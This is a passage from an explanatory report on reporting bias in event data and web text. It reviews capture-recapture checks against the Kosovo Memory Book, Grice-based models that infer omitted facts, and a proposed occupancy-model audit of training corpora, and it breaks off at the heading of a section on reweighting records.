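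In one simulation, Cook and colleagues used two sources that missed about 35% and 20% of events, at rates that depended partly on the events' supposed cause. An ordinary analysis pooled the sources and assumed that no event had happened when neither source reported one. Its confidence intervals never contained the true effect, even though only events missed by both sources were lost.

The same error seems to have affected research on mobile phones and violence. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared international news with a military database that holds almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. The news was more likely to report attacks in areas with mobile coverage, so mobile coverage seemed to increase violence in the news data. It had no effect in the military data.

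Weidmann also proposed a test for places without a military database. If journalists report the deadliest attacks everywhere, an effect that comes from selective reporting should weaken as attacks get deadlier. Data from an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa showed this pattern. The pattern suggests selective reporting but does not prove it, because phones might actually encourage small attacks more than large ones.

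### Testing an estimate in Kosovo

Kosovo provides a rare test of an estimate of the events that every source missed, whereas the Afghan comparison only checked news coverage. *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo, March–June 1999* (Ball, Betts and colleagues, 2002), a report for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, combined three sets of interviews with records of exhumations. These sources named about 10,000 victims, but many were duplicates, leaving only 4,400 different people. Ball and colleagues used the overlaps between sources to estimate that 10,356 Kosovar Albanians had been killed, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122.

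Two human rights groups later spent years compiling the Kosovo Memory Book, a register of everyone who died or disappeared because of the war. *A Triumph of Remembering* (Spagat, 2014) reports that the register lists 9,790 violent deaths for almost exactly the same three months. The list of 4,400 was less than half the register's count, and the estimate was only 6% above it. The register also includes non-Albanian victims, so the estimate exceeded the comparable figure by somewhat more than 6%.

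The estimates for individual regions were less accurate.

| Region | 2002 estimate | Later register | Estimate ÷ register |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,925 | 3,138 | 1.25 |
| South | 1,606 | 1,171 | 1.37 |
| East | 1,827 | 1,501 | 1.22 |
| West | 3,188 | 3,662 | 0.87 |
| All Kosovo | 10,356 | 9,790 | 1.06 |

The overall figure was close partly because an underestimate in the west offset overestimates elsewhere. The register gives no region within Kosovo for about 300 of the deaths, but that is too few to explain these differences. Spagat also found that the estimates were generally too high early in the period and too low towards the end, and he suspects problems in the original sources.

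This test depends on how complete and accurate the register is. Krüger and Ball (2014), in *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, compared the register with ten other databases and concluded that it was very unlikely to be missing more than a few tens of deaths. Patrick Ball had also led the 2002 study, so he was evaluating a record that could be used to check his own estimate. Spagat's separate review reached a similar conclusion. He also compared the register with a household survey that had estimated 12,010 violent deaths over a longer period, for which the register has 12,965. The survey's margin of error ran from 5,500 to 18,300, so this agreement is weak evidence.

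False reports may have inflated the 2002 estimate. The register's staff rejected 3,258 reported deaths, and Krüger and Ball note that 1,308 of the people reported as victims turned out to be alive. As in occupancy models, false records raise the estimate because they seldom appear twice. If the first newspaper in the original example had also printed 50 attacks that never happened, the estimate would have risen from 500 to 625 (250 × 150 ÷ 60).

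### What general web text lacks

All these studies count a defined event, such as a killing or a fatal incident at sea, in a stated place and period. Much of what people leave out of web text is not a defined event. A sentence saying that bananas are yellow describes no particular event that an analyst could look for in a second source. The phrase "was late" might refer to yesterday's train, a character in a novel or someone's habit.

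Even when records describe events, the analyst has to work out which ones describe the same event. Names made this possible in Kosovo, but news reports are harder to match. Weidmann compared 1,077 pairs of news and military records of deadly clashes in Afghanistan. He reports in Good Authority that only about half of the news records placed the event within 15 km of its true location, and that the casualty counts agreed in about half of the pairs. A rule requiring close agreement would therefore miss many real matches. If an analyst failed to match half of the 60 shared attacks in the newspaper example, the estimate would double to 1,000.

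The analyst must also know which source each record came from. The African conflict database draws on two named agencies, and the Mediterranean database lists the sources for each incident. General web text often doesn't identify its sources, and two pages may repeat the same agency report without attribution.

Some web pages do identify what they describe. In another study that Nichols reviews, researchers searched eBay for illegal ivory in the UK once a week for eight weeks in 2014. They used item numbers, descriptions and seller names to recognise items they had already seen, which let them estimate how many items the searches had missed.

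## Can a model of why writers omit facts recover what they left out?

Occupancy models and capture–recapture need several separate attempts to record the same thing, and most web text does not provide them. An analyst who knows why people leave facts out can sometimes infer the missing facts from a single text.

Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that people say as much as is needed and no more, offers a theory of why writers omit facts. If writers follow the maxim, what they leave out is informative. Someone who says that some of the apples are ripe implies that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said so. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013), originally a 1998 conference paper, uses this example to explain how a diagnostic system could learn from what its users do not report.

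Standard methods for incomplete data often assume that facts are missing at random, meaning that whether a writer omits a fact does not depend on the fact itself, given what the writer did record. News reports often break this assumption. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a report about "an Egyptian-born Canadian". The reporter mentions that the man is Canadian because readers would otherwise assume he was Egyptian. Sorower and colleagues account for this with a further rule, that writers should not mislead readers by omission.

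Suppose 1,000 articles each give a different person's birthplace, and 900 of these people are citizens of the country where they were born. Reporters state the citizenship of 5% of those 900 people (45) and 90% of the other 100 (90). Of the 135 people whose citizenship is stated, a third are citizens of their birth country. Of the 865 whose citizenship is left out, 855 are, or 99%. An analyst who assumed that citizenship was missing at random would expect the share among those 865 to be a third as well.

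### Hidden facts and weighted rules

Sorower and colleagues built a program that learns such patterns from facts extracted from news articles. For each event, the program represents what happened, which it can't observe directly, separately from what the article mentions, and uses rules to connect the two.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Writers mention true facts | If Denver won, the article says so |
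| What writers mention is true | If the article says Denver won, it did |
| One fact implies another | If Denver won, the other team lost |
| Writers omit what readers can infer | If the article names the winner, it does not name the loser |
| Writers mention exceptions | If someone is not a citizen of their country of birth, the article gives their citizenship |

Some of these rules conflict, and no writer mentions every true fact, so each rule has a weight. The probability of a combination of facts and mentions is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. A combination that satisfies a rule with a weight of 2 is therefore about 7.4 times as probable as one that breaks it, if both satisfy the same other rules.

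The program first proposes rules linking one fact to another and keeps those that the articles support best. It creates a matching rule about omission from each of these. It then sets the rules' weights by expectation–maximisation. It uses the current weights to guess the hidden facts, adjusts the weights to fit those guesses, and repeats both steps until the weights settle. Rules that do not help explain the articles end up with weights near zero.

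### Winners, losers and home teams

The main test used reports of American football games. A reader who knows which team won can work out which one lost, so a concise reporter needs to state only the winner or the loser. The researchers extracted 55 games by hand from stories about the 2010 season, and 98.2% of the reports stated only one of the two. They calculated that the figure would be 47.9% if mentions were missing at random.

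That calculation assumes that reporters decide separately whether to mention each fact. The result shows that the two decisions are linked, but not that omission depends on the missing fact. A reporter who always names the winner will leave out the loser whichever team lost. The pattern did not hold for home and away teams. Only 19.6% of reports identified exactly one of these, against a predicted 34.5%, and most identified neither. The maxim of quantity explains why a reporter would not mention both, but not why most reporters mentioned neither.

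To see how much missing information the method could tolerate, Sorower and colleagues made artificial reports from the results of real games. In each report, they kept at least one fact about the result and one about which team was at home, then omitted each remaining fact with a fixed probability. The table shows how the method performed when the training and test reports had the same omission rate.

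| Chance of omitting each remaining fact | Facts mentioned (%) | Reports with every fact (%) | Games fully reconstructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 91 | 62 | 100 |
| 0.33 | 81 | 31 | 99 |
| 0.50 | 69 | 8.5 | 98 |
| 0.67 | 64 | 5.5 | 92 |
| 0.83 | 52 | 0.4 | 61 |
| 0.97 | 42 | 0 | 41 |

The method needed few complete reports. Rules learned from reports with the lowest rate of omission also reconstructed every game from reports with the highest. When the program trained on the latter, however, it learned that the home team always wins. Sorower and colleagues consider this rule reasonable if suitably weighted, since home teams win somewhat more often. But taken literally, it turns a modest advantage into a certainty, a serious error when estimating a base rate.

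On the real reports from 2010, the method reconstructed all the games that the correct rules could reconstruct, while the version that assumed facts were missing at random reconstructed half. The program trained on only 56 game records. The researchers had cleaned these up with constraints learned from five complete records, such as that every game has exactly one winner. The task was also unusually easy, because the winner of a football game determines the loser.

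Citizenship and birthplace are less closely linked. In 182 articles, citizenship came up 583 times and birthplace only 25. When an article gave only a person's citizenship, the model gave a probability of 1.000 that the person was born in that country, compared with 0.565 for the missing-at-random version. Sorower and colleagues count the higher figure as the better result. But many people become citizens of a country where they were not born, and a reporter may have no reason to mention their birthplace, so a probability of 1.000 is too confident.

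The method was also expensive, because the computing it needed grew exponentially with the number of related facts.

### Clues in what writers take for granted

Gordon and Van Durme point out that Sorower and colleagues address only one part of reporting bias, in which a writer omits one fact because another implies it. Such omissions do not explain why people write more about murders than hugs. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that reveal what the writer expects to be normal.

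| Clue | Sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition (something the writer takes for granted) | "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs |
| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | Dropped glasses often break |
| Unusual gap in time | "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least daily |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches |

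These clues can reveal facts that people almost never state directly, but they seldom show how often something happens. A writer could be surprised that a dropped glass survived whether 60% or 95% of dropped glasses break. Some clues are weaker, since a mention of a blue pencil shows only that pencils are not always blue. Counting the clues would not give a reliable rate either, because people are more likely to write about dropping a glass than dropping a sock. Gordon and Van Durme note that even phrases used only to identify something are biased, with more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

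### Ideal writers and real ones

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) studied how much a program could learn about entailment from the text of writers who always followed the maxim. One sentence entails another if the second must be true when the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

Their ideal writer is more likely to add a sentence if it gives the reader new information, and less likely if it is long or complicated. After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" gives no new information, so only its length and complexity affect how likely the writer is to add it. The same is true when a writer says "I have a cat" twice. If x is the first sentence and y the second, x entails y when

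P(x, then y) ÷ P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) ÷ P(y, then stop).

For example, suppose that for every 1,000 writers who stop after "I have a cat", one repeats it. Then for every 1,000 who stop after "I have two cats", one should add "I have a cat". A program could check this without knowing what any of the words mean. (A later correction notes that pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.)

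The proof requires accurate probabilities for sentences that hardly anyone writes. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing four-word sentences by simple counting would take about 10 billion training sentences, and testing ten-word ones would take about 10 million times as many. Language models can estimate the probability of sentences they have never seen, so they might need less text. In an artificial language with only seven possible statements, simple models distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance.

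In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and found that real text did not fit the theory. On ordinary sentence pairs, the scores helped identify entailment, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Entailed sentences were too likely to follow, so using the test as proposed would have been less accurate than guessing. The original test worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or".

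People repeat themselves far more than an ideal writer would. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched six kinds of text for sentences entailed by the five before them and found rates from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.9% in a collection of news. Under their assumptions, the theory allows roughly 0.005%. About 44% of the examples repeated an earlier statement, often for emphasis, as when a restaurant reviewer complained about a lemon in his beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have contributed to the reversed result.

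Even if the test had worked, it would have revealed which statements follow from others, not how often anything happens.

A newer approach has a language model fill in what the writer left out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini add the missing background knowledge and reasoning to mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on both the pages and the additions. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages alone. A model could also improve by writing its own additions. It wrote four for each passage, chose one using weights that favoured simple additions that made the passage easier to predict, and trained on the results. Its scores kept improving for at least three rounds of this process.

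This is the same alternation between guessing and refitting that Sorower and colleagues used, but it would be risky for base rates. A model can often derive a missing proof step from the steps around it, but it cannot derive the share of people with diabetes from an article about one patient. It would probably fill in its existing estimate, and retraining would reinforce that estimate.

### When the theory of the writer is wrong

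Many people write to entertain, sell or persuade, and may leave out what a reader needs to know. Suppose 20% of used cars have been in a crash, and sellers disclose this for only a quarter of them. Then about 16% of the cars whose advertisements mention no crash have been in one, but an analyst who assumed that sellers disclose every crash would put the figure at zero. News previews can also mislead by omission, and *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) develops a system to detect and rewrite those that do.

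Listeners adjust their inferences to the speaker. When someone asks for "the tall cup", listeners usually infer that there is also a short one. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners stopped making this inference when they had heard that the speaker had a language impairment and the speaker also kept mislabelling objects and giving unnecessary detail.

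Tone also affects what people infer from a remark. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, told people that a woman had thanked her boss, and sometimes added that she had meant it. Across many such examples, a plain mention of something normal made people think it more typical of that person. They inferred that it was unusual for that person only when the speaker introduced it with "hey, guess what". A program that treated every unnecessary remark as a sign of something unusual would therefore often be wrong. Only 6 of the 28 language-model set-ups tested drew both kinds of inference.

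Assuming people are trying to inform can be worse than assuming they are not. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied programs that infer a person's goals from their actions. If someone keeps to the pavement, a program that treats this as a demonstration will infer that the grass is probably off limits, while one that treats it as ordinary behaviour will give that a lower probability. They proved that, when the person and the program share a goal, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching never gives a better result than the opposite mistake.

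One experiment tested this on the paths that 60 people took across a grid of safe and penalized tiles. The program designed for people who were teaching did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal program did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did no better than the literal program, although its model of them predicted their actions better. The experiment used paths rather than text, but the result is a reason to treat omissions as weak evidence when a writer's aims are unclear.

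An analyst cannot choose the right theory of omission by checking which one fits the text. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any model in which omission depends on the missing facts, another model that assumes they are missing at random fits the recorded data equally well. The two models generally make different predictions about the missing facts.

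Another test by Sorower and colleagues shows the problem. They collected 41 news stories about ships hijacked by Somali pirates. Of these, 25 gave only the country where the ship was registered or only its owner's country, and 16 gave both. The two countries differed in 14 of those 16. Both theories in the table fit these counts perfectly.

| Theory | Ships with the same country for both (%) | Chance that a story gives both if they match (%) | Chance that a story gives both if they differ (%) |
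|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 12.5 | 39 | 39 |
| Reporters always mention a difference | 66 | 7 | 100 |

Sorower and colleagues' model gave its answer for each missing country a probability of 1.000, and they describe the model as much more accurate than the missing-at-random version. But they do not report checking the 25 ships in a shipping register. Owners often register ships abroad, and a reporter who gives only the country of registration may not know who owns the ship. A few checks could distinguish between the two theories. If the countries matched for five ships chosen at random from the 25, the probability of that result under the missing-at-random theory would be only about 1 in 33,000.

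## How would an audit of a web corpus by these methods work?

An occupancy model could use the web pages that mention events to estimate how often those events happen, if several groups of sources cover the same places without copying one another. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a training corpus that uses this method. In the nearest work, *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) uses capture–recapture to score machine-generated text, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) uses it to estimate how many causes are missing from networks of people's causal claims. The design below is therefore a proposal, and the numbers in its worked examples are invented.

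### Sites, visits and detections on the web

| Ecology | Web corpus | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A county in a given month | Polk County, Iowa, in May 2021 |
| Species | A kind of event | A house fire |
| Visit | One source group's coverage of that county and month | Local news |
| Detection | A mention that software extracts from the group's pages | A report of a fire in Des Moines |
| Occupancy (ψ) | Share of county-months in which the event happened | 60% |
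| Detection probability (p) | Chance that one group mentions the event where it happened | 10% |

Cook and colleagues used nearly the same arrangement to study government repression in Africa, and they call occupancy models the method most similar to theirs. Each site was a country in a given month, and each visit was one news agency's coverage. An ordinary analysis of 1,092 country-months found no clear link between a country's income and repression. After they allowed for events the agencies missed, repression was significantly less common in richer countries. They concluded that the link had been hidden because the agencies were more likely to report repression in wealthy, populous democracies. They had no independent count of repression, so they could not check whether the corrected result was right.

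### Choosing events, places and sources

The auditor would first choose kinds of event that happen at a definite place and time. Some should be dull and others newsworthy, because the audit compares how readily people record them. Most should appear in an official register that gives the place and date of each event, so that the auditor can check the estimates later. The register and the audit must define each kind of event in the same way. For example, Gordon and Van Durme's figure of 83 plane crashes would have been about 19 times as high if it had included private flying.

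The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so one year has over 36,000 county-months. The auditor should draw a random sample of them, because estimates from places that already have plenty of web pages would apply only to such places.

A corpus contains too many websites to treat each one as a separate visit. Cook and colleagues point out that with hundreds of sources, each combination of reports becomes too rare to be informative. They suggest grouping sources that cover events in similar ways. Their example is ACLED, a dataset of political violence that drew on between 70 and 232 sources, although the top ten supplied nearly three-quarters of its events. They would sort its sources into international, national and regional groups.

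For American counties, the four groups could be national news, local news, official websites and personal posts. Zens and Sigman chose four groups because finer ones would have few records each and overlap heavily, while broader ones would hide real differences in what sources report. They classified sources by what they do rather than who owns them, so they counted ReliefWeb, a UN website, as media because it mainly republishes material from elsewhere. By the same logic, a police press release on a newspaper's website belongs with the official sources.

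### When silence counts as a missed event

Web pages seldom record that nothing happened, so the auditor has to infer non-detections from other records of the same place and time. Luza and colleagues did this for butterflies, and *Annual estimates of occupancy for bryophytes, lichens and invertebrates in the UK* does it for other wildlife. The auditor could count a county-month as visited if local news published anything about events there. If a county had no local news that month, the auditor should record a missing visit, not a non-detection.

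This inference fails for sources that cover only one subject. If a blog about unsolved murders never mentions house fires, its writer was not looking for them. In *Occupancy–detection models with museum specimen data*, Shirey, Khelifa and colleagues (2023) call this targeted sampling, as opposed to community sampling, in which a collector records every species found. They simulated 270 combinations of conditions and concluded that some datasets are unsuitable for occupancy models. The models estimated trends accurately when collectors had mostly sampled whole communities and the data covered more time periods.

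An auditor should exclude single-subject sources, because they don't cover events outside their subject. A general newspaper also ignores many dull events, but its editors could have reported them, so their choice not to is part of the detection probability that the audit is meant to estimate.

### Extracting mentions and fitting the model

Next, a language model would read the pages and extract the kind, county and month of each event. It would make mistakes, so people would have to check some of its output. ACORN, a method that Haucke and colleagues developed for wildlife surveys, could help the auditor decide which items to check and when to stop. But the items it selects are deliberately unrepresentative, so the auditor would also need to check a random sample of mentions to estimate what share are false.

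The model could let occupancy depend on a county's population, because larger counties have more of almost every kind of event. Detection could depend on how much each source group publishes about the county on unrelated subjects. Cook and colleagues used the number of stories unrelated to conflict this way, and found that each agency missed less repression in the countries it covered more. Unrelated coverage is useful because it affects whether sources report an event without directly affecting whether the event happens. If the relationships are complicated, the auditor could use separate neural networks for occupancy and detection, as Seo and colleagues did for birds.

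The auditor could run the same analysis on the original crawl and on the filtered corpus. If a kind of event had a much lower detection probability after filtering, the developers' filters would have removed records of it disproportionately. If the probability was already low in the crawl, the cause would be what people published or what the crawler collected.

### A worked example

Suppose the audit covers 1,000 county-months and four source groups. A dull event happens in 60% of the county-months, and each group mentions it in 10% of those. A newsworthy event happens in 5%, but each group mentions it in 70% of those. The table shows the expected number of county-months in which a given number of groups mention each event.

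| Groups that mention the event | Dull event | Newsworthy event |
|---|---|---|
| None | 794 | 950 |
| One | 175 | 4 |
| Two | 29 | 13 |
| Three | 2 | 21 |
| Four | 0 | 12 |

At least one group mentions the dull event in 206 county-months (21%) and the newsworthy event in 50 (5%), a ratio of about 4 to 1. The dull event actually happens in 12 times as many county-months as the newsworthy one. Adding up the groups' mentions gives an even less accurate ratio, with 240 mentions of the dull event and 140 of the newsworthy one.

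The overlap between groups indicates how many county-months had an event, including those no group mentioned. Each group mentions the dull event in 60 county-months on average, and any two groups share 6 of these, so the two-visit formula gives an estimate of 60² ÷ 6, or 600. For the newsworthy event, each group has 35 county-months and any two share 24.5, which gives 50. The full occupancy model combines all the groups in the same way.

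The estimate for the dull event would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the estimated ratio could plausibly fall anywhere between about 8 to 1 and 18 to 1. That range is wide, but it would still rule out the recorded ratio of 4 to 1. With only 100 county-months, the standard error would be about 28 points and the estimate would be nearly useless.

When data are sparse, technical choices can also change the answer. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* (2015) describes a case in which the same survey data gave an occupancy estimate of 56% or 80%, depending on which of two supposedly neutral sets of starting assumptions the analyst used. An auditor should report the results under several sets of assumptions.

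### Adding a few false records

Now suppose that 1% of visits to county-months without the event produce a false mention of it. Over four visits, about 3.9% of those county-months will get at least one false mention. The newsworthy event is absent from 950 county-months, so about 37 of them will have a false record, compared with the 50 where the event happened. The dull event is absent from only 400, so about 16 will have a false record.

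| Way of estimating | Dull event | Newsworthy event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of county-months | 600 | 50 | 12 to 1 |
| Mentioned by at least one group | 222 | 87 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Mentioned by at least two groups | 32 | 46 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Ordinary occupancy model | 681 | 94 | 7 to 1 |

Requiring two sources helps exclude false reports and works well for the newsworthy event, but it discards almost all the evidence of the dull event, which then looks rarer than the newsworthy one. The ordinary occupancy model comes closer to the true ratio of the two events, although it nearly doubles the number of county-months with the newsworthy event.

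A model that allows for false records could in theory recover both numbers. This is easier for the newsworthy event, because groups mention it in 70% of the county-months where it happened and 1% of the others. They mention the dull event in 10% and 1%, so the two sets of county-months are much harder to tell apart. The choice of model also matters with real data. In *Optimising sampling and analysis protocols in environmental DNA studies*, two models of the same DNA samples estimated that great crested newts lived in 26% or 47% of ponds. The higher estimate came from the model that did not allow for false positives, and the paper attributes part of the difference to this.

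These models can also fail to produce a usable answer. When that happened in *Mislabeled and Misunderstood*, a study of Indian mammals, the researchers went back to an ordinary occupancy model and counted only the sightings they were certain of. An auditor could do the same for newsworthy events, but might find too few mentions of dull events to be certain of.

A better solution is to add a source that is never wrong, even if it misses a lot. Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2013), in *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur*, estimated where wolf packs lived in northern Montana by combining hunters' numerous but unreliable reports with the known locations of packs with radio-collared wolves. Ignoring false reports led to overestimates of both the area wolves inhabited and how often they moved into or out of places. For a web audit, court records or inquest reports could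 be the reliable source. They would have to be separate from the registers the auditor set aside for the final check.

### Copied stories

The four groups are useful only if they find events independently, but news organisations often republish each other's work. Suppose the second group in the example reprints a fifth of the first group's stories that it would otherwise have missed. The table shows the estimates from those two groups alone, without any false records.

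| | Dull event | Newsworthy event |
|---|---|---|
| County-months in first group | 60 | 35 |
| County-months in second group | 71 | 37 |
| County-months in both | 17 | 27 |
| Estimated total | 253 | 49 |
| True total | 600 | 50 |

Copying hardly affects the estimate for the newsworthy event, because the two groups already shared most of their stories. It cuts the estimate for the dull event by more than half, because the groups had few genuine overlaps. The ratio falls from 12:1 to about 5:1, so copying can hide much of the reporting bias that the audit is meant to find.

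In simulations, Cook and colleagues' method tolerated moderate correlation between the sources' unexplained omissions, performing best of those they tested when the correlation was between −0.44 and 0.3. But the simulated sources missed only about 35% and 20% of events, so this tolerance may not extend to dull events that each group misses 90% of the time.

When developers deduplicate a corpus, they remove many word-for-word copies, though the page they keep may belong to the outlet that did the copying. Rewritten stories remain, and the auditor would have to trace them through shared quotations or credits to a news agency. Groups can also be linked without copying each other, as when a fire department's press release prompts both a local news story and a neighbour's post.

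### Wrong months and wrong counties

Many pages have no date, and others describe events from years earlier. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues found an excess of BlackBerry pages, which shows how long old material can stay online. If an extractor assigns an old event to the month when the page was crawled, it adds a false record to that month and may omit a true one from the month when the event happened.

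These errors matter more for rare events. Suppose 10% of the true mentions in the worked example end up in randomly chosen county-months. About 13 of the newsworthy event's 14 misplaced mentions would fall in county-months where it didn't happen, compared with only about 10 of the dull event's 24.

Ecologists have the same problem when an animal is just outside a site. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* found that an average of 4.3% of pika call detections were false, and that ignoring false detections raised estimated occupancy by 9%. Pikas, small relatives of rabbits, have a distinctive call, so the surveyors had probably heard real pikas from beyond the boundary. Counting a house fire that was just over the county line would be the same kind of error. News reports are also less accurate when an event has few observers, according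 to Weidmann's *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, which checked reports of location and severity against a military database.

The auditor could use only pages that state a date and place, but this would exclude many personal posts, which may be the best source for dull events.

### Events that are not equally newsworthy

"House fire" covers both a smoking pan and a fire that kills a family. If sources readily report deadly fires but almost never report smoking pans, the model will underestimate how many county-months had any fire. Suppose each group has a 2% chance of mentioning the dull event in half of the county-months where it happens, and an 18% chance in the other half. The average is still 10%, but the ordinary model would estimate that the event happened in 37% of county-months instead of 60%.

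More visits would help, but a web auditor cannot create more independent source groups. Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* of a bird that occupied 80% of sites and was either very easy or very hard to hear at most of them. The ordinary model estimated occupancy at 52% after two visits and only 64% after ten. In their simulations, researchers needed between 3 and 20 visits per site just to discover that detection was uneven. Four source groups might therefore be too few to reveal uneven detection in a web corpus.

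The auditor could instead define events more narrowly, for instance by separating fatal fires from minor ones. This would leave fewer mentions of each kind, and minor fires would still vary in how interesting they are.

Recording also varies over time and between places. *Unreported Realities* criticises researchers who compile event data for assuming that media reporting is consistent and constant. If a newspaper closed and the model did not account for it, fires could appear to decline even if their number had not changed.

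### Fiction, rumour and model-written text

An extractor could take the novels, satire, rumours and honest mistakes in a corpus for reports of real events. These false records may be especially common for rare events. *Characterisation of false-positive observations in botanical surveys* found that the rarer a plant was, the more likely a record of it was to be false. People also have more reason to invent a murder than a late bus. The worked example is therefore optimistic in assuming the same 1% rate for every kind of event.

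The extractor can also be wrong about a county-month where the event did happen. It might miss a report of a house fire but misread an advertisement for fireplaces as one. The model in *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* allows for such errors, which Royle and Link's original false-positive model did not. If the auditor ignored these errors, the source group would seem better at reporting fires than it was.

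Text written by language models would add false records, because a model can invent a local news story with a plausible place and date. It would probably invent the kinds of event that people already write about too much, because it learned from their writing. If such text raised the false-record rate for the newsworthy event from 1% to 2% per visit, about 74 county-months would have false records, compared with 50 that have real events.

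Language models can also rewrite one genuine report for dozens of websites. Deduplication may miss these copies, so they could look like independent confirmation. An invented story that spreads this way is worse, because false-positive models usually treat errors in different visits as unrelated. If two groups repeated the same invention, they would appear to have found the same event independently.

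An auditor could avoid most model-written text by using pages crawled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The results would then describe older corpora and might not apply to newer ones.

### Presence is not a count

An occupancy model estimates how many county-months had at least one event, not how many events there were, so ten house fires in a county in one month count the same as one. The estimate also depends on the size of the site. In the worked example, if the site were a county-year and months were independent, the dull event would happen in almost every county and the newsworthy event in 46% of them. The ratio of occupied sites would fall from 12 to 1 to about 2 to 1, even though the events were the same.

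Estimating how many events occurred from whether any occurred requires an assumption about how events cluster. If events happen independently and at the same average rate everywhere, a 60% chance of at least one dull event implies an average of 0.92 per county-month, and a 5% chance of at least one newsworthy event implies 0.051. There would then be about 18 dull events for every newsworthy one. If the dull events came in clusters, such as several fires in one dry month, there would be even more of them.

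Some models estimate how many events occurred from differences in detection, because sources are more likely to mention fires in a county that had many. This works if every fire has the same independent chance of being mentioned, but reporting bias violates that assumption. When Rhinehart and colleagues compared three models on birds with uneven detection, the one based on abundance was the most biased. Welsh and colleagues raised the underlying difficulty, which is that detection depends on how many events occurred, and nobody has observed that number.

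Cook and colleagues outline another approach, which models the true count and the reported count separately. It requires a sample of places where both counts are available, so that the auditor can learn how they relate. In practice, an audit to estimate base rates would first need some official counts.

### Checking the estimates against registers

The auditor should settle the definitions, source groups and model before looking at the registers reserved for the final check. Otherwise, they could easily keep adjusting the groups until the estimates matched those registers, and the match would prove nothing. The auditor could use other registers to develop the method.

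The estimates should be closer to the registers than the raw share of county-months with a mention is. This should be true for both dull and newsworthy events, because improving only the newsworthy estimates would not correct the ratio between the two kinds of events. The auditor should also compare the estimates with the registers for individual regions and periods. In Kosovo, the estimated total was only 6% above the later register partly because errors in different regions cancelled out.

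Registers have gaps too. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) studied how many deaths involving police were missing from US vital statistics and how many from lists based on news reports. If an audit estimated more deaths than a register contained, the register could be incomplete. Tracing a random sample of the disputed cases would help to show whether it is.

An audit that works for registered events might not work for unregistered ones. Officials who record an event often also issue a statement about it, which makes the event more likely to be mentioned on the web. Unregistered events may leave fewer and less reliable mentions, and an audit would be most useful for these events.

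### What the audit could not cover

The method needs some events that more than one group mentions. Suppose each group mentioned the dull event in only 1% of the county-months where it happened. About 24 county-months would have a mention, but there would be a 70% chance that no two groups mentioned the event in the same county-month. The model would then usually estimate that the event happened everywhere. If nobody mentioned an event, the data would fit equally well whether it never happened or happened every day. An audit therefore could not detect the forty people who used the icy step safely.

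Many things that people leave out are not events. Bananas are usually yellow, but "yellow banana" has no natural site where it is either present or absent. Almost every county has some yellow bananas every month, so an auditor couldn't use county-months to estimate what share of bananas are yellow. The auditor could treat each banana as a site, but hardly any banana has two independent descriptions on the web. The same problem applies to left and right in photographs, and to most of the common-sense knowledge that Gordon and Van Durme discussed.

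### Is it worth the cost?

When official statistics exist, asking a model questions and comparing its answers with them takes far less work than this kind of audit. Plečko and colleagues did this for 169 tasks. The comparison is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the model is wrong. It does not show whether the corpus caused the error, but a developer can investigate that by comparing the corpus with the same statistics. Neither comparison requires an occupancy model.

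Even a simple comparison of web pages with surveys takes considerable work. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues needed labels for more than 12,000 pages, although they found that the shares for a topic were fairly stable by 600 pages. An occupancy audit would also have to establish where and when each event happened, and whether the reports were independent. The worked example with false records has about 434 mentions across both events and all four groups, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 36 hours. Finding the relevant pages among billions would probably take much more work.

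An occupancy audit therefore makes sense only for events that have a definite place and date, that several independent groups report, and that no official body counts reliably. Small protests might qualify. A sensible first step would be a pilot on two or three events that do have an official register, at least one of them dull. If the occupancy estimates were no closer to the registers than raw counts of mentions were, there would be little reason to try the method on events without a register.

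## What should be changed once recording rates are known?

A developer who knows how readily people record different things could reweight the training documents, add missing text, or correct the model's answers. The first two require more training, while correcting answers works with an existing model.

### Weighting each record

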